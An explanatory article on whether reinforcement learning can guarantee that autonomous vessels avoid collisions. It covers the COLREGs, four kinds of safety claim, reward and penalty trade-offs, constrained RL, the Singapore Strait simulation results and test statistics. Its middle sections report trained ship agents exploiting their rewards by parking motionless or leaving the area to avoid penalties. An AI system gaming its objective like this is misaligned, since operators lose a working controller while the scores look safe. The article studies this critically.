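# Can reinforcement learning guarantee that autonomous vessels avoid every collision?

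## What would it mean to guarantee that a ship never collides?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers have used RL to train controllers that steer ships along a route and around obstacles and other traffic, so far mostly in simulation. Some of these controllers have finished every test voyage without a collision. It is harder to say whether they are guaranteed to avoid collisions, partly because people use the word "guarantee" for several quite different claims.

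### What an autonomous ship has to do

An autonomous ship can operate, to a varying degree, without human intervention. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes a range from automation with a crew on board, through remote control, to vessels that make their own decisions (IMO, 2026). In May 2026 it adopted the first global safety code for such ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and stays voluntary for at least two years.

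IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) divides navigation into four tasks: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the planned route. Keeping track of the surroundings includes predicting where everything nearby will be next. An avoiding manoeuvre must not create a new situation with intolerable risk, so a ship that avoids one ferry by steering into the path of another has not met the requirement. The Code's overall aim is the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship, which is much less demanding than zero collisions.

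Ships are hard to control. In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of the Singapore Strait from records of AIS, the radio broadcasts in which ships report their positions, and they explain why simulators made for cars are unsuitable. A test scenario for a self-driving car typically lasts seconds, whereas a ship takes from tens of minutes to over an hour to pass through one of their eight regions. During that time the ship cannot stop or turn quickly, and currents push it off course.

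*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) simulates a 175-metre container ship whose controller, outside emergencies, can change its speed by at most 0.048 metres per second every second. From 8 metres per second, about 16 knots, stopping at that rate takes nearly three minutes and some 670 metres. Two such ships meeting head-on at that speed close the gap between them by almost a kilometre a minute. The decision that makes a collision unavoidable can therefore come well before the collision.

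Many ships also cannot push themselves sideways. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (Meyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) models a vessel that can move forwards, move sideways and rotate, but has only two controls, propeller thrust and rudder angle. Engineers call such a vessel underactuated. To get out of the way, it must first turn and then travel, and it cannot directly counter a sideways push from wind or current.

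### The rules of the road at sea

Ships at sea follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), a 1972 convention that came into force in 1977. Under Rule 7, as printed in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* from the US ocean agency NOAA, a risk of collision exists if an approaching ship's compass bearing does not appreciably change. When in doubt, the crew must assume that the risk exists.

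For two power-driven ships in sight of each other, the rules distinguish three kinds of encounter.

- **Head-on.** The ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Each turns to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side. Neither has priority.
- **Crossing.** The ship that has the other on its own starboard side must keep out of the way. Maritime SA's *Rule 11*, a reprint of this part of the rules, adds that it should avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if circumstances allow.
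- **Overtaking.** A ship that comes up on another from well behind, more than 22.5 degrees aft of the line straight out from the other's side, must stay clear until it is finally past.

In a crossing or an overtaking, one ship is the give-way vessel and the other is the stand-on vessel. Suppose a ferry is heading north and a tanker approaches from the east, heading west. The tanker is on the ferry's starboard side, so the ferry gives way, normally by turning right and passing behind the tanker. It must do this early and turn far enough for the tanker's crew to see the change. Rule 8 discourages a series of small course changes.

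The tanker, by contrast, must hold its course and speed so that its movements are predictable. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the ferry is not taking proper action, and it must act once the two are so close that the ferry alone can no longer prevent a collision.

A programmer building these rules into a controller has to decide what counts as "early", "substantial" and "apparent", because the text gives no figures. Under Rule 2, a ship may also need to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The rules set out duties between pairs of ships, and these duties can conflict when three or more ships meet.

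Following the rules and avoiding collisions are separate properties. A stand-on ship can follow every rule and still collide because the other crew was asleep. Anyone who offers a guarantee has to say which property it covers.

### A ship that learns by trial and error

Meyer and colleagues' simulated vessel is a good example of how RL works because its task is small. The vessel is 4 metres wide, has a top speed of 2 metres per second, and must follow a given path past 20 circular obstacles, some of them across the path.

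Every 0.14 seconds the controller receives an *observation*, a list of numbers giving the vessel's speeds and rate of turn, how far it has strayed from the path and from the right course, and how close the obstacles are in each of 25 directions. The obstacle readings come from 225 simulated range sensors with a reach of 150 metres. The controller then outputs an *action*, here a thrust and a rudder angle. The simulator calculates where the vessel goes and returns a *reward*, a single number that is higher when the vessel makes progress close to the path and lower when obstacles are near. A collision brings a large penalty. The designers choose all of these amounts.

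The *policy* is the mapping from observations to actions, here a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is tiny by current standards. The policy and the rule for picking an action from it make up the *agent*. An *episode* is one simulated voyage, which ends when the vessel reaches its goal, hits something, or its total reward falls below −5,000. Each new episode has a new random path and new obstacles.

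Training changes the weights of the network, usually written θ. Meyer and colleagues use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), as do Krasowski and Althoff. PPO runs the current policy and estimates whether each action led to more or less reward than the policy would normally collect from that situation. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, limiting the size of each change so that one misleading batch of experience does not ruin the policy. The scores had levelled off after 1,157 episodes and more than four million time steps, which took about 48 hours on an ordinary processor.

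All of this serves one objective:

J(θ) = E[R], where R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at each step, R is the total reward for an episode, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible episodes weighted by their probability. Episodes vary because the obstacle courses are random and the agent's own choices are partly random during training. The algorithm looks for the θ that maximizes J.

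This agent learned in an environment with no wind, waves or current, where every obstacle stayed still. It had no other ships, so the COLREGs never applied.

### Four claims that sound alike

Let C equal 1 if a voyage includes a collision and 0 if it does not. This requires deciding what counts as a collision. Pham and colleagues count one when the outlines of two simulated hulls overlap, whereas an earlier simulator, ShipNaviSim, flagged any approach within 555 metres as a near miss. A controller could avoid every overlap and still have many near misses.

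With C settled, at least four different statements could pass for a promise that a ferry will not collide.

| Claim | Formula | What it might look like for a ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Hard guarantee | C(w) = 0 for every case w in W | If there is one other ship, slower than 10 metres per second, and the radar is exact, the ferry never hits it. |
| Probability bound | P(C = 1) ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ | With 95 percent confidence, the ferry collides on at most one crossing in 10,000. |
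| Cost budget | E[K] ≤ d | Averaged over all crossings, collision damage comes to at most 500 euros per crossing. |
| Clean test record | C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N = 0 | The ferry made 100 simulated crossings and hit nothing. |

In the *hard guarantee*, w is one complete case, specifying where the ships start, how the other ship moves, what the current does, and how large the sensor errors are. W is the set of all cases that the stated assumptions allow. A rare case in W counts as much as a common one, because a collision in any of them makes the guarantee false. The guarantee does not cover cases outside W.

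Such a guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions, which can be narrow. Krasowski and Althoff state five for their own proof. The encounter takes place on the open sea, without fixed obstacles or traffic separation zones. There is exactly one other ship, and both are power-driven. The controlled ship moves exactly as a simple set of equations prescribes. Its sensors measure the other ship's current state without error. At the start, no collision avoidance rule applies yet. Under these assumptions, they prove that their agent obeys a formal version of the COLREGs. They state explicitly that they did not prove it never collides, but only observed no collisions in their tests.

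A *probability bound* limits the risk of collision rather than ruling it out. The limit on the risk per voyage is ε, while δ covers the chance that the evidence happened to make the ship look safer than it is. The bound holds only for voyages like those that produced the evidence, so a figure from summer traffic may not hold in winter. Small risks also add up over many voyages, so a ferry that makes 20 crossings a day could meet the bound in the table and still have a collision about every 16 months.

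With a *cost budget*, K is the total cost of a voyage on a scale the designer picks, and only its average has to stay below d. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the voyage, and nothing else has a cost. Then the average cost is the probability of a collision, and a budget of 0.01 permits one collision in every hundred voyages. If K is money, the 500 euros in the table allow one 5 million euro accident in every 10,000 crossings if the rest are uneventful.

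Much of the research called "safe reinforcement learning" offers this softer kind of guarantee. Krasowski and Althoff note that most methods either include risk in the reward or add constraints to the optimization problem, and that most cannot provide hard guarantees, which they think physical vehicles need. Whether a ship can meet that standard is a separate question, but the distinction seems logically sound to me, because a controller can perform very well on average and still wreck a ship on a particular voyage.

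Unlike the other three, a *clean test record* is about the past. It describes what happened on N particular voyages, and the outcome of the next one doesn't affect whether it is true.

The hard guarantee is the strongest of the four. As long as voyages stay inside W, it implies the other three: the collision probability is zero, the average number of collisions per voyage is zero, and no test produces a collision. None of the other three implies the hard guarantee. For example, a controller that collides at random on one voyage in 1,000 violates the hard guarantee. But it satisfies a probability bound of one in 100, stays within a budget of 0.01 collisions per voyage, and has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 independent tests without a collision.

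Meyer and colleagues report that their agent's collision avoidance rate "stabilizes at 100%" once a parameter that trades path-following against caution is low enough. This rate is the share of test episodes that end without a collision, so 100 percent means that the agent had no collisions in 100 test episodes at that setting. They tested nine settings, each on 100 random courses. The share of voyages that reached the goal ranged from 84 to 100 percent, and only the two most cautious settings achieved 100 percent. But at those settings the vessel strayed 67 and 81 metres from its path on average, compared with 22 metres at the least cautious setting.

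A probability bound or a cost budget could guarantee "100 percent collision avoidance" only if ε or d were exactly zero, and no finite number of test voyages can establish that. The phrase can therefore mean either that no collisions occurred in testing, as it does when the figure comes from counting episodes, or that there is a hard guarantee, which requires a proof and a list of the assumptions behind it.

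## Why does training by reward not produce a guarantee?

Training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward. A collision subtracts from that total, but enough reward for progress can outweigh it. The best policy by this measure can therefore still collide occasionally. Training may also fail to find the best policy, or find one that is best only in the simulator.

### The price of a collision

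The reward that Meyer and colleagues designed for their small vessel shows how the trade works. In every time step without a collision, the vessel receives

r = λ · (path term) + (1 − λ) · (obstacle term) − 1.2λ

If it hits an obstacle, it receives −2,000 · (1 − λ) instead, and the episode ends.

The path term reaches its maximum of 3 when the vessel follows the path at full speed, and falls when the vessel slows down, turns away or drifts off. The obstacle term is always negative. Its size grows with the inverse square of the distance to whatever the range sensors detect, and an obstacle straight ahead counts about seven times as much as one directly to the side. A fixed penalty of 1.2λ stops the vessel from collecting reward by sitting still on the path. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much path following matters compared with avoiding obstacles.

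At λ = 0.5, the penalty for a collision is 1,000. Suppose a shortcut adds 5 to the reward but raises the probability of a collision by p. The expected reward then changes by about 5 − 1,000p, which is positive when p is below 0.5 percent. An agent that maximizes expected reward will therefore take the shortcut at an added risk of 0.4 percent but not at 0.6 percent. The exact threshold also depends on the rest of the voyage, because a collision forfeits the reward the vessel would still have earned.

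Five units of reward is very little here. At full speed and λ = 0.5, the vessel earns 0.63 more per step on the path than 20 metres to the side of it, which adds up to 5 units in just over a second. If it stays 20 metres out for half a minute, it forgoes about 135 units. By the same arithmetic, avoiding that detour would justify an added collision risk of more than 10 percent. The obstacle term and the reward lost when a collision ends the voyage reduce that figure, but not to zero.

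PPO also discounts future rewards, in this study by a factor of 0.999 for each 0.14-second step, so a collision 140 seconds away counts only 37 percent as much as an immediate one. This hardly matters for a boat that moves at 2 metres per second. It would matter more for a large ship, whose crew may have to act several minutes before a collision, unless the designers chose longer steps or a weaker discount.

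Meyer and colleagues trained a single network with λ as one of its inputs and gave λ a new random value in each training episode, so they could run all nine of their test settings on the same network. The third column below shows the collision penalty divided by the most that path following can earn per step, which is the number of steps of perfect path following needed to offset the penalty.

| λ | Collision penalty | Equivalent in perfect path following | Episodes that reached the goal | Average distance from path |
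|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 87% | 22.1 m |
| 0.9 | 200 | 17 seconds | 84% | 22.2 m |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.6 minutes | 88% | 23.2 m |
| 0.1 | 1,800 | 23 minutes | 95% | 27.0 m |
| 0.01 | 1,980 | 4.3 hours | 98% | 33.7 m |
| 0.001 | 1,998 | 43 hours | 99% | 41.4 m |
| 0.0001 | about 2,000 | 18 days | 99% | 54.8 m |
| 0.00001 | about 2,000 | 180 days | 100% | 66.8 m |
| 0.000001 | about 2,000 | 4.9 years | 100% | 80.8 m |

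Below λ = 0.1 the collision penalty barely changes, but the reward lost by taking a detour falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next, so the vessel takes wider and wider detours. Even in the last row, the collision penalty is still finite.

In the first row, λ = 1, so there is neither a collision penalty nor an obstacle term, yet the vessel still reached its goal 87 times out of 100. This is probably because a collision ends the episode, and with it the reward for following the path, and because the network had also learned to avoid obstacles in episodes with a lower λ.

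An episode that missed the goal did not necessarily end in a collision. All of these figures come from calm water with stationary obstacles.

### Why not make the penalty larger?

If a vessel could choose only from a short list of manoeuvres, and the list included a safe one for every situation, a large enough penalty for collisions would make the best policy a safe one. Suppose every dangerous manoeuvre carries at least a 1 percent risk of collision and adds at most 50 to the reward. With a penalty above 5,000, the expected penalty for each dangerous manoeuvre exceeds 50, which is more than the vessel could gain from it.

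Steering is continuous, so a vessel can always take a slightly smaller risk. Suppose each metre cut from the safety margin earns 1 extra unit of reward, and cutting x metres adds a collision risk of x²/10,000. With a collision penalty of 1,000, the best choice is to cut 5 metres, at a risk of 0.25 percent, and with a penalty of 10,000 it is to cut half a metre, at a risk of 0.0025 percent. Each tenfold increase in the penalty makes the risk a hundred times smaller, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

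An infinite penalty for collisions would be useless for training. Every policy causes some collisions at first, so all of them would have an average reward of minus infinity, and the algorithm could not rank them.

Large penalties also have a practical side effect, which Larsen, Teigen and colleagues (2021) encountered in *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms’ Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters*. They trained simulated vessels to follow an 8-kilometre path using the RL algorithms PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. The penalty for a collision was 10,000 once all the factors in their formula were applied, and a vessel received a further penalty whenever it was near an obstacle.

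All four agents had nearly perfect collision avoidance scores. But when the test included four stationary obstacles along a straight path, only the PPO agent reliably got past them. The DDPG and SAC agents stopped when they came to an obstacle, and the TD3 agent stayed at the starting point. In the episode that Larsen and colleagues plot, all three waited until the limit of 10,000 time steps.

Larsen and colleagues suspect that the two penalties together discouraged any policy that brought the vessel near an obstacle. The agents then rarely reached the end of the path, so they had no evidence that continuing would be rewarded. The researchers concede that poorly tuned settings may also have contributed.

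They then cut the collision penalty to 1,000 and removed the penalty for being near obstacles. Under the new reward, a motionless vessel lost 1 point per second, so waiting 1,000 seconds drew the same penalty as a collision. In the hardest training environment, the DDPG agent's average progress along the path rose from almost nothing to 84 percent, and the TD3 agent's to 90 percent.

A stationary vessel can avoid every collision in a simulator. At sea, it would still obstruct other ships, and a stand-on vessel that stops violates its duty to keep its course and speed.

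PPO avoided this trap in Larsen and colleagues' tests, but it can still fall into it. In *Navigating the Trade-Offs*, Krautwig, Wans and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents for a 5-metre vessel with nine combinations of reward weights and tested each for 200 episodes. Agents received a reward of 20 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for hitting an obstacle or leaving the permitted area. A further penalty applied near obstacles, with a weight of 0.1, 1 or 5.

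With stationary obstacles and an obstacle weight of 5, one agent never collided, but it reached its target in only 22 percent of episodes and left the area in the other 78 percent. At that weight, an obstacle 25 metres away reduces the reward by 1.84 per step, so 22 steps at that distance cancel the 40-point difference in reward between arriving and failing.

A better policy was available, though. An agent with the same obstacle weight but twice the reward for heading towards the target arrived in 89 percent of episodes, also without a collision. An agent with half the original reward arrived in 51 percent and mostly ran out of time in the rest. The success rate therefore went from 51 to 22 to 89 percent as a single weight doubled and doubled again, which a designer could hardly have predicted.

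The results were less extreme with one stationary and two moving obstacles. Collision rates ranged from 0 to 7 percent, and only one of the nine combinations had no collisions. At the highest weight on heading for the target, the collision rate rose from 5 to 7 percent when the obstacle weight was raised from 0.1 to 1, then fell to 2.5 percent when it was raised to 5. The rise was from 10 collisions to 14, which could easily be chance. Still, the results show no sign that designers can steadily reduce collisions to zero just by adjusting a weight.

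Realistic tasks need more terms, and each brings another weight to choose. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds up seven, including progress towards the goal, speed, violations of the COLREGs and intrusions into a protected zone around each ship. The COLREGs term is difficult because a single moment does not show whether a ship has obeyed the rules. Judging compliance only at the end of the voyage would make it hard for the agent to learn which action had caused the result, so the study checks compliance repeatedly during the voyage, each time after a fixed delay.

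*Sim2Sea* (2026) notes that most work combining ship control with navigation concentrates on shaping the reward. However, including a collision term in the reward does not ensure a low collision rate. Pham and colleagues included one in their simulator of the crowded Singapore Strait, and learned policies still collided in 20 to 45 percent of episodes.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

If nobody knows the right price for a collision, the designer can set a limit on collisions and let the algorithm work out the price. This is constrained reinforcement learning. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), a study of road vehicles, adopts it on the grounds that reward shaping alone offers no formal guarantee against catastrophe. The problem becomes

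maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r is its expected total reward, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. If only collisions count as a cost, J_c can be the probability of a collision. *Unified Planning-Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this form for underwater vehicles, with a collision probability of at most ε.

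The most common method, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), combines the two quantities with a Lagrange multiplier, a number μ that acts as an adjustable price:

L(π, μ) = J_r(π) − μ · (J_c(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, PPO improves the policy as usual, with μ as the current price of one unit of cost. In the second, the algorithm compares the average cost in the latest batch of voyages, Ĵ_c, with the budget and corrects the price:

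μ ← μ + η · (Ĵ_c − d)

The step size η controls how fast μ changes, and μ never goes below zero. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to keep an underwater vehicle within an average power budget.

Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of collision and each batch contains 1,000 voyages. After a batch with 30 collisions, the penalty for collisions goes up. After a batch with 2, it goes down because the policy is safer than the limit requires, and the next policy can take more risk in exchange for reward. This makes sense for a limit on electricity use, where staying below the limit gains nothing. For collisions, it means that training can push the collision rate back up toward the limit when doing so increases reward.

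Setting d to zero removes the allowance for collisions. The penalty weight can then only rise or stay the same, so the method becomes an automatic version of the ever-larger penalty, with the same incentive to keep the vessel parked. The weight also stops rising whenever a batch of voyages has no collisions. A policy that collides once in 10,000 voyages will produce a collision-free batch of 1,000 about 90 percent of the time.

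A low average collision rate can also hide a high risk in some conditions. Imagine a ferry that meets fog on one voyage in 20, collides on a fifth of those foggy voyages and never collides in clear weather. Its overall collision rate is 1 percent, which meets the budget, but passengers on a foggy voyage face a 20 percent risk. The designer could set a separate limit for fog, but that limit would also be an average, over thick and thin fog, busy and quiet days, and other conditions.

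The cost limit may not even hold during training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many constrained algorithms ensure safety only after they converge. Their own method draws many possible models of how the vehicle moves and looks for a single policy that respects the cost limit in all of them. They prove that, with high probability, the limit then holds in every training episode.

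The proof assumes a known bound on how wrong the initial model can be, and at least one policy that is safe from the start. It can also require a very large number of sampled models, but Vignola and colleagues use far fewer in practice. Even when all the conditions are met, the theorem limits only the expected cost of an episode, so an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

The label "safe reinforcement learning" is little evidence by itself that a method avoids collisions. In *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that penalties and bans on certain actions prevent some unsafe behaviour without fully solving the problem, and they propose a safe RL method for ships to address this. Its success rate for collision avoidance during training was 91.3 percent. This is far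 from a guarantee, although the finished policy probably performs better because agents deliberately try poor actions while they learn.

### What training can miss

Even if a designer found a reward whose best policy never collides, training would still have to find that policy. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that although a large enough neural network can in theory represent any suitable steering rule, nothing guarantees that a network of practical size will be able to, or that training will find the right weights. PPO changes the policy in small steps, so it can also settle on one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Krautwig and colleagues' agent that kept leaving the area may well be an example.

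Training by reward teaches a network little about rare situations. PPO learns from the situations that the current policy gets into, so each situation influences the network roughly in proportion to how often it comes up. A dangerous arrangement of obstacles that occurs once in 10,000 episodes had only about an 11 percent chance of appearing in Meyer and colleagues' 1,157 training episodes. If it never appeared, the network will still output some thrust and rudder angle when it meets that arrangement, but training will not have tested whether the action is any good. As the policy improves, it gets into trouble less often and so produces fewer examples of how to get out of it.

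More training does not help if the network never receives the information it needs. Larsen and colleagues found this when they moved their agents from the training environment to simulated stretches of the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, with real terrain and recorded ship traffic. The stationary obstacles in training had an average radius of 300 metres, but one of the new areas, Sorbuoya, had islands only 30 to 50 metres across.

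The vessel had 180 range sensors with a reach of 1.5 kilometres. To keep the network's input short, the software grouped them into nine sectors of 40 degrees and reported only how far the vessel could travel in each before the gaps became too narrow. A large island blocks a sector from far away, but a small one leaves plenty of room on either side, so the software reports the sector as open.

An island 40 metres across fills a 40-degree sector only when it is about 57 metres away. The sector counts as blocked somewhat earlier, once the remaining gaps are narrower than the vessel. The sector's reading then jumps from 1.5 kilometres to the island's actual distance. At its top speed of 10 metres per second, the vessel covers 57 metres in about six seconds.

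The island could also disappear from the readings again if the vessel began to turn and the island moved to the border between two sectors, since both sectors could then read as open. The network had no memory of earlier readings, so it steered as if the island had never been there.

The PPO agent had performed well in all three areas with the original reward, but with the simplified reward it had the worst collision avoidance of the four agents in Sorbuoya. Larsen and colleagues think the old penalty for being near obstacles had hidden the blind spot by making the vessel keep its distance from everything. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by keeping the new reward and changing the sensor processing.

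The blind spot limits what any reward can teach. If open water and water with a small island produce identical input, a network without memory must respond to both the same way, so no penalty can teach it to turn for the island but go straight in open water.

Even a policy that is perfect in simulation may still fail at sea, because the simulated ship and water differ from real ones. Larsen and colleagues left wind, waves and currents out of their simulation, and they expect their controllers would not transfer well even to a physical scale model crossing the fjord.

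Krautwig and colleagues measured part of this effect by testing an agent trained in calm conditions among stationary and moving obstacles in simulated waves and wind of up to force 6 on the Beaufort scale. Its collision rate rose from 1.5 to 8.5 percent, then fell to 1 percent after another 400 training episodes with wind and waves. A different agent, tested with a single moving obstacle, had a collision rate of zero in calm conditions and 4 percent in wind and waves. The same extra training lowered that rate only to 1.5 percent.

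Extra training therefore helps a good deal, but only against disturbances that someone thought to simulate. Training at sea would remove the need to guess which disturbances matter, but this kind of RL agent has to experience collisions to learn to avoid them. Larsen and colleagues consider that too costly, slow and risky with a real vessel, and suggest adding a safety filter to the trained controller before anyone uses it on the water.

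## How often do trained agents collide, and what does a perfect test score prove?

Pham and colleagues found collision rates of 20 to 45 percent in tests on 21,341 recorded voyages through the anchorages of the Singapore Strait. Adding a safety layer cut the rates to between 1.1 and 3.4 percent. The studies of small vessels used far fewer tests, with only 100 or 200 episodes per setting.

### Collisions in the Singapore Strait

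Each test episode begins where a real cargo ship or tanker entered one of four anchorage areas between October and December 2024. The controller takes over the ship and moves it every 10 seconds. The ship has to come within 100 metres of where the real ship anchored or left the area, at roughly the same time. The original voyages lasted between 5 minutes and an hour. All other ships repeat their recorded movements, whatever the controlled ship does.

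The simulator represents each hull as a long shape with rounded ends, based on the ship's length and width. The true collision rate could be higher than the simulator reports, because it checks for overlapping hulls only every 10 seconds, which can miss a brief collision, and leaves out small craft that carry no AIS transmitter. However, a real crew might get out of the way, which a replayed ship cannot do. This probably matters little here, since 89 percent of the ships that one controller hit in the AEW area were at anchor.

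Pham and colleagues first trained a network to copy what human crews did in the recordings from January to September. They then tried to improve on it with RL. One method, QC-FQL, learned from the recorded voyages which actions lead to more reward, without any practice in the simulator. Another, ReinFlow, let the imitation network practise in the simulator and adjusted it with PPO. The last column of the table shows the imitation network with a safety layer called PAR. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of episodes that reached the goal, and the second is the percentage with a collision.

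| Area | Test episodes | Imitation | QC-FQL | ReinFlow | Imitation with PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 7,600 | 89.4 / 20.4 | 92.0 / 20.3 | 92.5 / 21.3 | 89.6 / 1.1 |
| AESPA | 7,068 | 93.1 / 45.1 | 96.2 / 44.6 | 94.8 / 46.4 | 92.6 / 3.4 |
| AEPBC | 4,219 | 89.8 / 27.8 | 94.3 / 27.5 | 92.6 / 28.5 | 90.6 / 1.9 |
| AWW | 2,454 | 77.7 / 25.4 | 85.8 / 24.0 | 82.2 / 25.5 | 81.5 / 2.3 |

RL raised the share of ships that reached their goals by about 2 to 8 percentage points in every area, but it changed the collision rate by at most 1.4 points. A third method drew 16 proposals from the imitation network and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. With this method, ships reached their goals in 96.7 percent of AEW episodes but still collided in 20.5 percent.

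The reward is a likely explanation. Before scaling, an agent earned 200 points for arriving and lost 20 for each step in which hulls overlapped, and a collision did not end the episode. A ship that hit an anchored tanker for one step and then arrived still gained about 180 points, minus a small penalty for coming so close. QC-FQL and ReinFlow also kept the new policy close to the imitation policy, which limited how much it could change and could also explain the result.

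The human crews whose behaviour the network copied had no collisions when the simulator replayed their voyages in AEW and AESPA. In AESPA, the median human voyage stayed at least 76 metres from every other vessel, whereas the median voyage under the imitation network came within 8.5 metres of one. A network can therefore follow human tracks quite closely on average and still hit ships, because a small deviation is enough to cause a collision in a crowded anchorage.

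### The safety layer that cut collisions

PAR, short for Predictive Action Refinement, is a set of hand-written rules that checks the network's plan before the ship carries it out.

1. The network proposes its next four movements, which cover 40 seconds.
2. PAR assumes that the ship then carries on in the same way and that up to ten nearby ships keep their present speed and direction. It calculates where all the hulls will be over the next 160 seconds.
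3. If no hulls overlap, the ship normally follows the network's plan.
4. If they do overlap, PAR runs the same check on 14 alternatives. In some the ship slows down, in some it turns by up to 24 degrees to either side, and in some it steers for the goal. From those without an overlap, PAR picks the one that makes the most progress.
5. If every option leads to an overlap, PAR picks the one with the largest predicted clearance.

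The check, which repeats every 10 seconds, removed 91 to 95 percent of the collisions. The share of ships that arrived stayed about the same or rose somewhat. Even so, the lowest collision rate was 1.1 percent, or about one collision in 90 voyages.

These low rates do not come from RL, because the network underneath PAR was trained by imitation and the layer itself was not trained. In another experiment, Pham and colleagues drew 256 proposals from the imitation network, discarded those with a predicted overlap, and chose from the rest by predicted reward. This reduced collisions by only 23 to 27 percent compared with the same procedure without the overlap check. Apparently the 256 proposals often included no good avoiding manoeuvre, while a short hand-written list of turns and slowdowns usually contained one.

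The collision rate depends on how quickly the simulated ship can turn and change speed. PAR's replacement manoeuvres may turn the ship by at most 3 degrees every 10 seconds and change its speed only very gradually. In one set of runs, removing those limits lowered the collision rate in AESPA from 3.5 to 0.8 percent. Allowing turns of only 2 degrees and no changes of speed raised it to 6 percent. Pham and colleagues chose the middle setting because they thought the settings with the fewest collisions were too permissive for large ships. None of these limits comes from measurements of a particular ship, and they do not apply to the network's own movements.

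PAR also needs steady position data. It estimates another ship's speed from two positions 10 seconds apart. If each position is off by about 10 metres, independently of the other, the speed estimate is off by about 1.4 metres per second, and the forecast position 160 seconds later is off by about 225 metres. An anchored ship then seems to be sailing away, or into the controlled ship's path. Pham and colleagues found that PAR no longer reduced collisions when independent errors were 10 metres or more.

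### Earlier agents that learned the rules of the road

Older studies tended to test whether an agent could handle an encounter properly rather than measure how often it failed. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues used PPO to train an agent to control a simulated 1.26-metre model of a supply ship in calm water. It trained among circular obstacles and other vessels that sailed in straight lines. The agent's penalty for being near another vessel depended on whether that vessel was to port, to starboard or behind, which encouraged the agent to follow the COLREGs.

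In head-on encounters the agent turned to starboard, as Rule 14 requires. In crossings it usually passed behind the other ship, but it crossed ahead, with a good margin, when the other ship approached from more than 45 degrees off. The researchers then moved the agent to a reconstruction of the Trondheim Fjord with real terrain and recorded traffic. They show individual voyages but give no collision rate.

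One of the three fjord scenarios, Froan, is an archipelago of hundreds of small islands. The agent sailed through them without difficulty when alone, but struggled when it met another ship in a narrow passage. In training it could always sail around the circular obstacles, and it tended to get lost looking for a way around in a strait that had none. Test voyages would not have revealed this weakness, however many there were, unless they included a meeting in a narrow strait.

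Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) continued this line of work in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, with the same model ship and again in calm water. They used numerical measures of collision risk in place of rules that require "substantial" action without defining it. Their agent switched between following its path and avoiding other ships in line with the COLREGs, both in isolated encounters and in simulations based on recorded traffic. They concentrated on Rules 14 to 16 and left out Rule 6 (safe speed) and Rule 8 (clear, early manoeuvres), which they considered particularly hard to quantify.

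### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller has an unknown probability p of colliding on any one voyage. The chance that it completes N independent voyages without a collision is

(1 − p)^N

An agent that collides on 10 percent of voyages has about a 0.003 percent chance of completing 100 voyages without a collision. At a collision rate of 1 percent, the chance is 37 percent. Completing 100 voyages without a collision therefore practically rules out a collision rate of 10 percent, but is compatible with a rate of 1 percent.

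To get a single figure, statisticians usually draw the line where a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the collision rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For large N this is very close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Voyages without a collision | 95 percent upper bound on the collision rate |
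|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 7,600 | 0.04 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent |

The small vessel that Meyer, Robinson and colleagues tested in 2019 had no collisions in 100 episodes at its more cautious settings, which puts it in the second row. Its true collision rate on such courses may well have been zero or close to it, but the test alone cannot rule out a rate of nearly 3 percent. At that rate, a ferry making 20 crossings a day would collide about four times a week.

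A designer needs about 30,000 test voyages without a collision to show with 95 percent confidence that a ferry collides on at most one crossing in 10,000. If one collision occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 voyages. For 99 percent confidence, the designer needs about 46,000 voyages without a collision.

One ship sailing around the clock would need about 20 months to complete 30,000 half-hour voyages. Pham and colleagues ran their imitation network at 22,400 steps per second on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the same voyages take about four minutes in simulation. It is harder to find enough different situations to test. Their largest anchorage test set, for AEW, has 7,600 episodes. If a controller completed all of them without a collision, and if they were all independent, the upper bound on the collision rate would be about one in 2,500 voyages.

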